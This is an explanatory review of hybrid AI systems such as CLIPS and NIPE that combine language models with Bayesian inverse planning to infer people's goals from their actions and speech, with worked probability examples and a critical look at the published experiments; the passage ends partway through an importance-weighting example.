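# Hybrid systems that combine language models with structured inference over human goals

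## How a person's goal can be inferred from what they do

Hybrid systems for goal inference combine a language model with an explicit reasoning procedure to work out what a person is trying to achieve. The language model interprets what the person said or suggests what they might want. The reasoning procedure, usually some form of Bayesian inference, calculates how well each possible goal accounts for what the person did and said. Researchers have tried these systems on simulated household chores, puzzle games, and building tasks that a person shares with a robot.

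A person carries three plates to the table, sets them down and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request doesn't include a number, so the helper has to work out how many to bring. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) gave this problem to their hybrid system, CLIPS, in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. Their table-setting tasks have twelve possible goals, which combine one to four places with one of three settings: plates only, plates and cutlery, or plates, cutlery and bowls.

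Three plates on the table count heavily against one or two places, because a person who wanted two would have stopped at two. The request counts against plates only. That leaves three or four places, with or without bowls, and four is the worse fit, since someone laying four places would probably have fetched the last plate or asked for it. Three forks and three knives is the sensible bet. (Whether the person also wants bowls is still open, but it makes no difference to the forks.)

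### Bayes' rule over goals

The helper in this story starts with a hypothesis space, the set of goals it considers possible. Each goal g has a prior, P(g), its probability before any evidence comes in. Each also has a likelihood, P(a | g), the probability that the person would do a if g were their goal. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of the goal after the evidence:

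P(g | a) = P(a | g) × P(g) / [sum of P(a | g′) × P(g′) over every goal g′ in the hypothesis space]

The denominator only makes the posteriors add up to 1. Beliefs change only when an action is more probable under some goals than others, so an action that is equally probable under every goal leaves the posterior equal to the prior, however striking the action looks. A goal missing from the hypothesis space keeps a probability of zero whatever the evidence.

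### Inverse planning

The prior can be uniform and the arithmetic is easy, but the likelihood is hard to determine. One could record many people pursuing known goals and count what they do, but that takes a lot of data and doesn't work for a room that nobody has recorded. Inverse planning instead assumes that people tend to choose actions that get them what they want with reasonable effort. An observer can then work out a sensible plan for each goal and check whether the person's movements look like that plan.

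*Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) presented an early version of the idea, and *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gave the fullest statement of it. Baker and colleagues compare inferring a goal to seeing. Computer graphics turns a scene into an image, and vision recovers the scene from the image. In the same way, planning turns a goal into actions, and an observer recovers the goal from the actions. Their work made an older idea quantitative. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had described an "intentional stance", in which an observer predicts behaviour by assuming that an agent acts rationally on its beliefs and desires. Developmental psychologists had also found that infants of six to twelve months already expect even simple moving shapes to take efficient routes.

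The test cases were small mazes in which a dot moves across a grid towards one of three marked points: A in the upper right corner, B in the lower right, and C at a place that varies. A wall rises from the bottom edge between the dot's starting point and the right-hand corners. If the wall is solid, the dot must go over the top to reach either A or B, so its early steps reveal little about which it is heading for. If the wall has a gap, a dot bound for B would go through it, so a dot that goes over the top is probably not heading for B. The same movement supports different inferences in the two mazes because the alternative routes differ.

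### The Boltzmann choice rule

People are not perfectly efficient, though, and a model that gave zero probability to every detour would break at the first wasted step. The usual remedy is to treat the person as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose cheaper actions more often than costly ones without always choosing the cheapest:

P(a | g) ∝ exp(−βQ)

Here Q is the expected cost of reaching goal g after taking action a, and β sets how reliably the person picks the lower-cost option. They act at random when β = 0 and almost always take the best route when β is very high. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) omits the minus sign because it counts costs as negative numbers. The exponential turns any score, positive or negative, into a positive weight. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026)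 cites Luce (1959) for it.

Take a person with two equally likely goals who can step left or right. A step left leaves a total cost of 3 under goal 1 and 5 under goal 2. A step right reverses the costs. With β = 1:

P(left | goal 1) = e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵) = 0.0498 / 0.0565 = 0.88

P(left | goal 2) = e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻³) = 0.0067 / 0.0565 = 0.12

After the person steps left, the posterior for goal 1 is (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88. This equals the likelihood of the step under goal 1 only because the priors are equal and the step's likelihoods under the two goals sum to 1. If goal 1 had started with a prior of 0.1, the same step would have raised its probability to only 0.45.

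Changing the other numbers shows what each part does:

- A second step left with the same gap in costs raises the posterior for goal 1 from 0.88 to 0.98.
- With β = 0.5, a less reliable person, the first step alone gives 0.73.
- If the person also says something that is three times as probable under goal 2, the posterior after one step drops from 0.88 to 0.71.

That last line is why the helper combines speech and movement in one calculation. It multiplies the likelihoods of the two, assuming that once the person's goal and plan are fixed, what they say does not depend further on how they moved.

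Baker and colleagues note that a high β fits shortest paths very well but noisy paths very badly. A helper that sets β too high therefore overrates a person's efficiency and will treat one careless step as strong evidence about their goal. This is a case of misspecification, a mismatch between the model of the person and how the person behaves.

### How well the model matches human judgment

In the first 2009 experiment, sixteen participants watched 99 short clips of the moving dot and rated how likely each goal was at the moment the clip stopped. A model in which the dot has one fixed goal correlated with their ratings at 0.82. Allowing for a subgoal along the way raised this to 0.93, and allowing the dot to change its goal raised it to 0.97. The paper gives the example of a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs back. A model with a single fixed goal can explain this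 only as erratic movement, while a model with changing goals can also explain it as a change of mind. All of these models use the same rule of inference, so the improvement comes entirely from better assumptions about goals.

A rule that needs much less computation did almost as well. It assumes the goal is whatever the dot has most recently moved towards, ignoring the rest of the path, and it correlated at 0.96. The difference came mostly from a few clips in which the latest steps were ambiguous but the earlier route was not. In those clips, people who had seen the dot go round the wall rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the simpler rule rated them about equally likely. The gap was wider in a second experiment, where participants judged earlier moments of a path they had seen to its end, with correlations of 0.95 for full inference and 0.91 for the simpler rule. This is decent evidence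 that people integrate a whole path when they need to. However, easy tests will not separate full inference from a good shortcut, and a maze with three labelled goals is a fairly easy test.

The same method extends to goals that concern other people. Even young infants can tell whether one agent is helping or obstructing another that is trying to do something, such as climb a hill or open a box. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) proposes a model of how people infer such social goals, based on inverse planning with more than one agent.

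### Planners, PDDL, probabilistic programs and assistance games

An inverse-planning system gets the costs in the Boltzmann rule from a planner, an algorithm that searches for actions leading from a given state to a goal. Ordinary planning needs one such search, but inverse planning needs one for every goal under consideration, and often more as the situation changes, so the computation required grows with the number of possible goals.

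A planner needs a formal description of the world, and a standard notation for this is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. The 2025 survey *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* describes its two files. The domain file holds the fixed rules, which are the possible facts and the actions with their preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. For the dinner table, the domain file might contain a "grab" action whose precondition is that the person stands next to an item and whose effect is that they hold it. The problem file would list the forks in the drawer and state that three of them should end up on the table. According to *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), planners reliably expose errors such as undeclared objects and misused predicates. They cannot expose a goal that is well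 formed but wrong, such as four forks on the table instead of three.

A probabilistic program uses random choices to describe how data arise, and software can work backwards from the data to infer their causes. Chandra and colleagues give the example of Ali, who picks a bar after work, and Zoe, who does not know where he works. The program draws a workplace at random, then draws a bar, giving better and nearer bars a higher probability. Running it forwards simulates possible evenings. Once Zoe has met Ali at a particular bar, inference gives a posterior distribution over his possible workplaces, in which those near that bar are more probable than before.

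Such programs are short but easy to get wrong. Chandra and colleagues give an example in WebPPL, a general-purpose probabilistic language, that models Zoe, who hopes to find Ali. The program looks natural and runs without an error message, but it mixes up what Zoe chooses with what she is uncertain about, so it wrongly predicts that the two will almost certainly meet.

In an assistance game, the observer also helps. The person knows the goal, and the assistant must infer it while acting. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a game in which both players share one reward, which depends on parameters that only the person knows at the start. The paper traces the model to Fern and colleagues (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), who used other names for it. Because the assistant's reward depends on the true goal, asking or waiting can be better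 than guessing.

The assistant should also keep the whole posterior, not just the most probable goal. Suppose goal 1 has probability 0.88 and the assistant can take one of two actions. The first saves the person 2 units of effort under goal 1 and none under goal 2, while the second saves 1.8 units under either goal. The first has an expected saving of 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 units, so the second is better, even though goal 1 is very probably right.

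A person who knows that a helper is watching may act partly to be understood, which complicates the inference. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that the assistant's belief after an action depends on the person's entire policy, including what they would have done if they had other goals. The gap in the wall was a simple example of this.

### What the language model can do

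Given some opening words, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. The model can therefore supply a likelihood for speech, meaning the probability that a person with a particular goal would say a particular sentence. For example, it can estimate how probable "Could you get the forks and knives?" is from someone who wants cutlery for three, and how probable it is from someone who wants a bottle of wine. A hybrid system can use a language model in four different ways, and the model's mistakes cause different problems in each.

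A language model can translate ordinary language into formal statements, such as a PDDL goal. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six models the informal goals that video-game testers write. All six were correct more than 92% of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash (no longer a recent model), reached 96%. Some of the failures came from ambiguous wording, which a system that helps people has to handle. If it commits to a single translation, it discards the other possible meanings before inference begins.

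A language model can score how likely an utterance or an action is under each goal. CLIPS uses one to score utterances. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) extends this to actions. Its language model lists what a person would plausibly do under each candidate goal, then compares the list with what they did. An inaccurate score skews the posterior, but later evidence can still outweigh it.

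A language model can propose hypotheses about a person's goal. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a system called GOOD, which adds and drops goals written in ordinary English as a conversation goes on, so it doesn't need a fixed list. GOOD also scores the goals itself, by having the language model play the user under each one. However, if the right goal is never added to the list, it can't be inferred using Bayes' rule.

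Finally, a language model can write the model used for inference, either the rules in a PDDL domain file or a whole probabilistic program. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* surveys the planning side of this work. Of the four uses, this one saves the most human labour, but an error in the written model can distort every likelihood that the system computes.

Zhi-Xuan claims in *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* that CLIPS is much more reliable than language models alone, but it needs a planner, an explicit model of the person and computation that grows with the number of goals. Sceptics doubt that the added reliability justifies these requirements while language models keep improving. They appeal to the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake hand-built knowledge.

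## Hand-written models that use a language model to interpret speech

Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Plan Search (CLIPS) uses a hand-written model of the person, with a language model only to interpret what the person says. Tan Zhi-Xuan (surname listed as either Tan or Zhi-Xuan) developed the approach in a doctoral thesis at MIT under Vikash Mansinghka and Joshua Tenenbaum. Lance Ying co-led the CLIPS paper.

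Tan (2024) argues in *Research Statement* that language models can understand almost any phrasing of a request but have a poor record at planning and at theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and intend. Tan concludes that a system should use the language model to parse speech and leave the rest to algorithms built for it. Zhi-Xuan's thesis describes the language model as a "likelihood function" inside a probabilistic program. It scores sentences and never picks a goal or an action. The thesis calls the wider method "rational AI engineering", which means building a system from separate modelling and inference routines that together obey the rules of probability.

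If this works, it has some attractive consequences. Words and movements both enter the calculation as probabilities, so nobody has to decide in advance which should count for more. The language model can be small, and CLIPS used one with only 6.7 billion parameters for its puzzle tests. When the evidence is thin, the posterior stays spread out, and the assistant can choose help that is useful under several goals. The planner also produces only plans that work, at least in the world that its PDDL files describe. (That qualification matters. Tan writes of "correctness guarantees", but a guarantee about a plan doesn't cover a mistake in the description of the world.)

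In the grant proposal *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence*, Tan (2025) acknowledges that explicit probabilistic methods used to be too slow for real-time use and lacked convenient software. Tan believes newer algorithms and tools can overcome both problems, and plans to build a web-browsing assistant on top of CLIPS. In early 2026, Tan presented the approach in a talk, *Engineering Rational Cooperative AI via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, 2026).

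### From a joint plan to a sentence

CLIPS models how a person's goal leads them to say something, and inverts that model to infer the goal. In the model, the person has a goal and makes a joint plan to reach it, with actions for both themselves and the assistant. They carry out their own part, expect the assistant to do the rest, and occasionally say something about the plan.

Many of the tests use a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems. The person wants one of four coloured gems, some of which are behind locked doors. A key opens one door of its own colour and then disappears. A robot can fetch keys, hand them over and unlock doors, but it can't pick up gems. Someone who wants the yellow gem might plan for the robot to bring a particular red key while they walk towards the red door.

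Planning for both sides at once is a simplification. In a fuller model, the person would consider what the assistant believes about their goal, the assistant would consider what the person expects it to believe, and so on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this regress because the full game is intractable in general and people may not reason that strategically. They draw instead on research into joint intentionality, the idea that people who cooperate direct their actions towards a shared goal and expect others to do the same.

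The program turns the joint plan into speech in four steps:

1. At each moment, the person speaks with a fixed probability.
2. If they speak, the program runs the joint plan forward and keeps only the salient actions. In the puzzle these are picking up keys, handing them over and unlocking doors. Walking doesn't count.
3. It picks a random subset of these actions, at most three in the puzzle, and writes them as a formal command such as `(handover you me key1) where (iscolor key1 blue)`.
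4. A language model puts the command into English, for example "Hand me the blue key." Its prompt contains 18 commands paired with sentences as examples.

The random choice in step 3 allows for people leaving things out. In one test problem, the person asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS picks up both.

The name `key1` in the command is a placeholder for any blue key. If the room has two blue keys, the command and the sentence are the same for either one. The language model does not have to determine which key the person means, because the plan behind the command already involves a particular one.

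When a sentence u arrives, CLIPS doesn't use the language model to write anything. It lists the commands c that each plan could have produced, has the language model score the sentence against each command, and adds up the results:

P(u | plan) = sum of P(u | c) × P(c | plan) over every command c

In the example of the person who can step left or right and has two possible goals, suppose they say "Can you pass me the red key?", and the language model gives this sentence a probability of 0.2 if the command is to hand over a red key and practically zero otherwise. Suppose also that this command has probability 0.1 under the plan for goal 1 and 0.5 under the plan for goal 2. The sentence then has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 under goal 1 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 under goal 2. (Real sentences have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratio matters.) The fivefold difference comes entirely from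 the plans, because the language model's probability is the same in both cases.

This division of labour is most persuasive here because the language model only has to recognise that the sentence is a normal way to ask for a red key, which even a small model can do.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose base models, which are trained only to continue text, because further training on instructions or human preferences can make a model's probabilities overconfident. An overconfident model might assign almost no probability to an unusual but reasonable phrasing, which would shift the posterior too far.

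### Updating the belief without counting the assistant's own actions

CLIPS keeps a weight for each possible goal and its plan. At each time step, it multiplies the weight by the likelihood of what the person did and, if they spoke, by the likelihood of what they said.

In the two-goal example, the step to the left had raised goal 1 from 0.5 to 0.88. The request for the red key brings it back down:

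P(goal 1 | step, request) = (0.88 × 0.02) / (0.88 × 0.02 + 0.12 × 0.10) ≈ 0.60

The step favours goal 1 by a factor of about seven and the sentence favours goal 2 by a factor of five, so goal 1 is still slightly more likely.

CLIPS allows for uncertainty about how efficiently the person acts by using 33 values of β, the reliability parameter in the Boltzmann rule, from 1/8 to 32. If the person wanders, the lower values gain weight, and the person's later movements count for less as evidence of their goal. In the puzzle, CLIPS also uses four sets of action costs, because some people prefer to hand over most of the work even when sharing it would be quicker.

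When the assistant infers the person's plan, it should leave out the likelihood of its own actions. The joint plan predicts both agents' actions, and an outside observer watching two people who follow the same plan would be right to multiply in both likelihoods. But the assistant doesn't know the person's plan, so its own actions aren't evidence of what that plan is.

Suppose one gem lies in the open and another is behind a door that only the assistant can unlock. The assistant would wait with probability 0.9 under a joint plan for the open gem, since it would have nothing to do, and with probability 0.1 under a joint plan for the locked gem. If it counted its own waiting as evidence, one idle turn would raise the probability that the person wants the open gem from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second would raise it to 0.99. The assistant would become almost certain that the person needs no help because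 of its own inaction.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that earlier work on cooperative inference made this mistake. Their remedy comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose do-operator marks an action that someone sets from outside, as opposed to one that they merely observe. Writing h for the person's action and r for the assistant's, the update becomes:

P(goal, plan | u, h, do(r)) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(u | plan) × P(h | plan)

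The model has no term for the probability of r. The assistant's actions still matter indirectly, because they change the situation that the person responds to. If the assistant opens a door and the person walks through it, that is evidence about the person's goal.

### Choosing how to help

The assistant then picks the action with the lowest expected cost, averaging over the possible goals according to their probabilities.

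Suppose fetching key A leaves a cost of 4 if the person has goal 1 and 10 if they have goal 2, while fetching key B leaves a cost of 6 either way. Before the person speaks, key A has an expected cost of 0.88 × 4 + 0.12 × 10 = 4.7, so it is the better choice. After they speak, its expected cost is 0.60 × 4 + 0.40 × 10 = 6.4, so the assistant should fetch key B, even though goal 1 is still more probable.

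One of the test problems has the same structure. The person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two. Door 2 is on the most efficient route to the blue gem, which CLIPS considers more likely than the green one, but Door 3 leads to both gems. CLIPS unlocks Door 3. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested an assistant that samples one goal from the posterior and follows the plan for it. That assistant unlocked Door 2 on average 66% of the time, which could have left the person unable to reach the green gem. In the household tasks, it chose 65% of the right actions, compared with 100% for the expected-cost rule.

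The expected-cost rule calculates costs as if the assistant would learn the true goal immediately after its next action, so it assigns no value to gathering information. Tan describes how a CLIPS assistant that is unsure how many forks to bring could ask, but the published system cannot ask questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list clarifying questions as future work.

### An earlier model that only watched

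Using a language model to calculate the likelihood of an utterance had already worked well in a simpler setting. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) models an outside observer who watches a person and a robot and infers what the team is trying to achieve. The model treats the pair as a single agent with one goal and one plan, and uses GPT-3 to score the person's instruction. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the person would seem to have no reason to speak if both already knew the plan, but they argue that the assumption is good enough for an observer and takes much less computation than tracking what each one believes about the other.

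The study used 20 scenes in six mazes and recruited 120 people, half of whom saw the instructions. In one scene, a person who can reach the green gem alone asks a robot, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The model and the people who saw this request immediately rate the two gems nearest the blue door as the most likely goals, because a rational person wouldn't need help with the green gem and would have asked for the red door if they wanted the red one. People who didn't see the request reached the same conclusion only when the robot unlocked the door.

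The model's posteriors correlated with human judgments at 0.965 when both the model and the people had the instructions, and at 0.925 when neither did. When only the people had them, the correlation fell to 0.87. That gap is fairly small because by the end of a scene the movements reveal the goal even without speech. The instructions helped most at the start, where the model gave the true goal a probability of 0.64 with them and 0.25 without.

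These correlations might be lower elsewhere, for two reasons. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, so the test doesn't include the false starts and odd requests of real speech. They also chose the noise setting that fitted human answers best, although the fit stayed close over a wide range of settings. Outside the formal tests, they noticed that the inference could go wrong if the person stood still for a few extra turns. CLIPS uses a range of β values partly to address this kind of problem.

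### What the CLIPS experiments found

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 Doors, Keys & Gems problems and 25 household problems in the VirtualHome simulator. In each problem, the assistant watched a person act and heard an instruction, then had to help. The person was simulated and followed a plan for the true goal. For Doors, Keys & Gems, the researchers also showed 15 problems to each of 100 people and asked them which gems the person might want and how the assistant should help.

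They compared CLIPS with versions that used only the language or only the actions. Another comparison was a "literal" assistant, which follows the instruction without considering the person's goal. They also tried GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. These are the puzzle results:

| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Share of the right help chosen | Length of plan relative to CLIPS | Correlation with human goal judgments |
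|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 0.85 | – | – |
| Language only | 0.55 | 0.83 | 1.26 | 0.74 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.40 | 1.68 | 0.15 |
| Literal assistant (efficient version) | – | 0.54 | 1.55 | – |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.37 | – | 0.10 |

Guessing among the four gems would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, so GPT-4V and the actions-only version did barely better than chance. No method could reach 1.00, because in some problems the evidence fits several gems equally well.

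The cleanest evidence comes from the versions of CLIPS that observe only language or only actions, because they differ from the full system only in what they observe. They use the same map, planner and rule for choosing help. Neither version performs nearly as well as the full system, which is good support for combining language and actions in one posterior.

CLIPS's lead over human raters is weaker evidence. The standard errors are 0.05 for CLIPS and 0.04 for people, so the gap of 0.07 could easily shrink in a larger test. People also ticked the gems they considered possible instead of giving probabilities, and ticking more than the single most likely gem never raised their average bonus. The agreement between CLIPS and people is more impressive. A typical rater's goal judgments correlated with the group average at 0.85, so CLIPS matched the group average more closely than most individual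 raters did.

In the household problems, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from language alone and 0.25 from actions alone. It always fetched everything the person needed, though some of what it fetched was unnecessary. The researchers didn't collect human judgments or test GPT-4V here, so the claims about human-like inference and about language models apply only to the puzzle. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024) presents CLIPS as able to infer that someone is making pizza from "Can you prepare the vegetables while I knead the dough?", but the cooking problems in the experiments had only six possible goals, three salads and three stews.

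The main results also depend on when the assistant stops updating its beliefs. CLIPS stopped once it had heard the instruction, to match what the human raters saw. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran a version that kept watching the person, which greatly helped the actions-only assistant. In the puzzle, its share of the right help rose from 0.40 to 0.90, and its plans went from 68% longer than CLIPS's to 15% longer. In the household tasks, its plans were only 3% longer. They were also shorter on average than those of the CLIPS version that kept watching, because in one problem that version and the simulated person kept reacting to each other without making progress. Language therefore matters most when the assistant has to commit early, because an assistant that can wait gets much of the same information by watching the person.

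In one of the 30 puzzles, CLIPS was badly wrong about the person's goal. The person had acted inefficiently, so their movements suggested that they wanted a different gem, and CLIPS confidently did the wrong thing. The assistant that draws a goal at random sometimes helped here because it occasionally drew the right one.

### Whether the comparison with GPT-4V was fair

Tan points out that CLIPS was 2.5 times as accurate as GPT-4V while using a much smaller language model. MIT CSAIL's *Thesis Defense*, the abstract for the thesis defence, claims more generally that assistants like CLIPS achieve "much higher success rates" than language models alone. The GPT-4V result is weak evidence for that broader claim.

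CLIPS received an exact description of the world in PDDL: where every wall, door and key was, what each action did, and which four goals were possible. GPT-4V had the same instructions as the human raters, but they watched an animation of the person's movements while it saw only a picture of the final frame. It also had to answer without worked examples (zero-shot), while CLIPS's language model had 18 for its much easier job.

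GPT-4V's written answers show that it often misread the picture, referring to labels that weren't there and failing to notice which gems were behind which doors. It reasoned about goals better than it read the picture. For example, it understood that a person who asks for a red key probably wants to open a red door, but then looked behind the wrong door in the picture. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that a strong language model might do significantly better with a symbolic description of the scene. They add that producing such a description from a picture is itself a hard spatial problem, which is true, but CLIPS didn't have to solve that problem either.

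The experiment didn't include a language model that reads the same description as CLIPS and then reasons freely about the goal, so it can't separate the benefit of Bayesian inference from the benefit of a perfect map. The literal assistant had the map too, but it can't serve as this comparison because it could only match the sentence to a command. In the puzzle, it stopped helping once it had carried out that command, which partly explains why its plans were so long.

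Nobody appears to have published a rerun of these 30 problems with a language model from 2025 or 2026. An exact repeat is impossible because OpenAI had withdrawn curie, the small model that CLIPS used for the puzzle, by January 2024. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect similar results from curie's replacement.

The closest evidence comes from *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025), which uses similar puzzles on a grid with keys, doors and gems. The coordinates of every object are written out, so the task doesn't depend on reading a picture. This format would test CLIPS's rivals much more fairly. In one worked example, the assistant collects the two nearest of three red keys and passes them to the person, who needs to open two red doors.

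*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) compares human judgments with those of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which is trained to produce a long intermediate text before it answers. In one puzzle, people thought an agent was probably heading for gem B, because it would have taken a closer key for any other gem. o3 rated gems A and B about equally likely. When people learned that keys could be reused, they rated A and B equally likely, since one key could now open both doors on the way to A. All the language models tested on their own, including o3, now favoured B alone.

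The paper also found factual errors in o3's explanations, even where its final ratings resembled people's. However, OpenAI hides o3's actual reasoning, so o3 wrote these explanations on request, and they may not show how it reached its answers. The errors suggest that reasoning models still had trouble with this kind of inference in 2025, but this is only one example, and o3 is no longer a recent model. The claim that CLIPS outperforms language models on their own is well supported for GPT-4V with a picture, but it remains untested for current models with a map.

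### NIPE: translating a story for an inverse planner

A companion system uses the language model for more of the task and allows a closer comparison between people and models, since both are given the same text. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, asked people and models to infer goals from short stories about a game show. A contestant called Alice is trying to reach a gold, silver or bronze trophy on an obstacle course. The story describes the course, the rules and something Alice does, and the reader rates how likely she is to be trying for each trophy.

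NIPE uses GPT-3.5 to translate the story into code, one kind of sentence at a time. A sentence about the layout, such as "The silver trophy is behind 1 door", becomes a condition on the map, and the program then generates a grid that satisfies it. A sentence about the rules becomes part of a PDDL action. A sentence about Alice becomes either a subgoal, such as having a red key, or a series of steps. NIPE then infers the goal by ordinary inverse planning, without the language model. The prior probability of each trophy is proportional to 1 divided by the planning cost of reaching it.

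In one story, the gold trophy is two steps east of Alice, the silver is three steps south, and the bronze is five steps south. Alice walks four steps south. A prior based only on the number of steps to each trophy gives 0.48 to gold, 0.32 to silver and 0.19 to bronze. Her first three steps bring her closer to both silver and bronze, so they count against gold and leave silver ahead of bronze by five to three. The fourth step takes her past the silver trophy. Bronze takes the lead if that step is more than about 1.7 times as probable under bronze as under silver, and the ratio should be well above that, because someone who wants the silver trophy is unlikely to walk past it. People and NIPE both strongly favoured bronze. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured silver when asked directly.

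The 18 stories fell into four groups. In one group, any key opened any door. In another, keys opened doors of the same colour, and in a third they opened only doors of a different colour. The last group had no doors and described distances and directions. Ying and colleagues recruited 46 people and left out six who disagreed with the majority on most of their stories. NIPE's posteriors correlated with the average human ratings at 0.93, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5.

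GPT-3.5, which does NIPE's translation, went from nearly useless to very good when it only had to translate. This is probably the best evidence for limiting the language model to translation. GPT-4 did well on the ordinary key stories, but its ratings had almost no correlation with people's when keys opened doors of a different colour. In one of those stories, Alice picks up a yellow key, the gold and silver trophies are behind a yellow door, and the bronze is behind a red one. GPT-4 rated gold and silver at 6 out of 7 and bronze at 1, which would be right only if keys opened doors of their own colour.

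The language models on their own were again at a disadvantage, because they worked zero-shot while NIPE's translator saw two or three examples from the same set of puzzles. Ying and colleagues also didn't test chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, though they name this as a next step. In their printed example, GPT-4 gives its ratings first and explains them afterwards. Reasoning models reason before they answer, so the test provides little evidence of how well they would do.

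NIPE's translation step could fail without anyone noticing. The program checks that the code is valid and runs, and if the check fails, the language model tries again. But valid code can still mistranslate the rules. For example, the rule that a key must match its door and the rule that it must not match differ by little more than a "not", and both run. If the language model left out the "not", NIPE would carry out exact inference in the wrong game and make the same mistake as GPT-4.

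Ying and colleagues don't report how often such errors happened or how many attempts the program rejected. The close match with human judgments, including in the stories with the unusual rule, suggests that serious errors were rare. In pilot runs, the results also varied little between translations, so the researchers used one valid translation per story. But the setup left little room for error, because the only part of the rules the language model could change was the action for unlocking a door, and the map generator allowed only a restricted set of layouts. There would be many more ways to mistranslate a story about an ordinary kitchen.

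NIPE also picks one reading of each sentence before inference starts, so it can't use Alice's behaviour to correct a misreading. CLIPS can, because it keeps every command on its list as a possibility and uses the person's actions to help decide between them. Ying and colleagues suggest a similar approach for NIPE, in which the language model would score how well a sentence fits each possible description of the world instead of producing just one description.

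## Language models that propose possible goals and preferences

CLIPS and NIPE start from a list of goals that somebody wrote in advance, such as four gems or three trophies. Nobody can write a complete list for a housemate who walks into the kitchen, because they may want tea, a snack, a phone charger, ten minutes alone or something else.

Zhi-Xuan, Lunis and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models as Informative Goal Priors in a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, noted that Bayesian models of goal inference are typically limited to small, fixed lists of goals. They suggested that people don't need such a list because a setting brings certain goals to mind, such as cooking in a kitchen or catching a plane at an airport. Language models learn many of the same associations from text, so the researchers used them within an inverse-planning system to supply candidate goals and starting probabilities.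 These probabilities were more useful than those from a simpler "structural baseline", but the published abstract has no numbers, so it's hard to say how much they helped.

Later systems mostly follow the same routine. The language model takes a description of the scene and the person's actions so far, and suggests goals that would fit. The system then explicitly calculates how probable those actions are under each goal. Goals that explain the actions poorly lose probability and are dropped, and the language model suggests new ones as the person continues to act. The system therefore has to plan for only a handful of plausible goals instead of every possible goal.

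### Guessing a word from a tower of blocks

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) develops this routine in detail for a game called Block Words. Someone stacks lettered blocks into a tower to spell a word, and an observer tries to guess the word. It can be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks can spell. Nine to eleven blocks allow about 150 to 800 words, so exact inference has to simulate hundreds of plans.

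Suppose the person puts an "i" on top of "nk", which suggests they might be spelling "pink". Then they put a "t" on top of the "p". A program that only completes partial words would still suggest "pink", because the letters "ink" are still there. Under inverse planning, "pink" becomes unlikely, because someone who wanted to spell it would now have to remove the "t" to reach the "p".

The program combines both kinds of reasoning through sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a weighted sample of hypotheses and updates it with each observation. After every action, it does four things:

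1. It proposes N new words that would complete what the person has built so far.
2. It simulates a plan for each new word and gives the word a weight, which depends on how well that plan explains everything the person has done.
3. It multiplies the weights of the older words by the likelihood of the latest action.
4. It draws N words from the combined collection according to their weights, and merges any duplicates.

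The experiment proposes words using an n-gram model, a simple statistical model that predicts each letter from the few before it, rather than a large language model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues planned to extract goal suggestions for other settings from large language models later. The experiment therefore supports proposing and checking as a method, but provides little evidence about how good a large language model's proposals would be.

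### Prior, proposal and likelihood

The weight in step 2 makes it possible to use a biased source of suggestions without inheriting its bias. If Q(g) is the probability that the source proposes goal g, the weight is:

weight of g = P(g) × P(actions | g) / Q(g)

Dividing by Q(g) compensates for how often the source suggests each goal. The more often a goal comes up, the smaller the weight it gets each time. Statisticians call Q a proposal distribution and these weights importance weights.

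Take someone who has just filled a kettle. A language model, asked a hundred times what they want, answers "tea" 80 times and "instant soup" 20 times. In this household, the two are in fact equally common. The person then reaches for a bowl, which has probability 0.1 if they want tea and 0.4 if they want soup. The correct posterior for soup is:

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8

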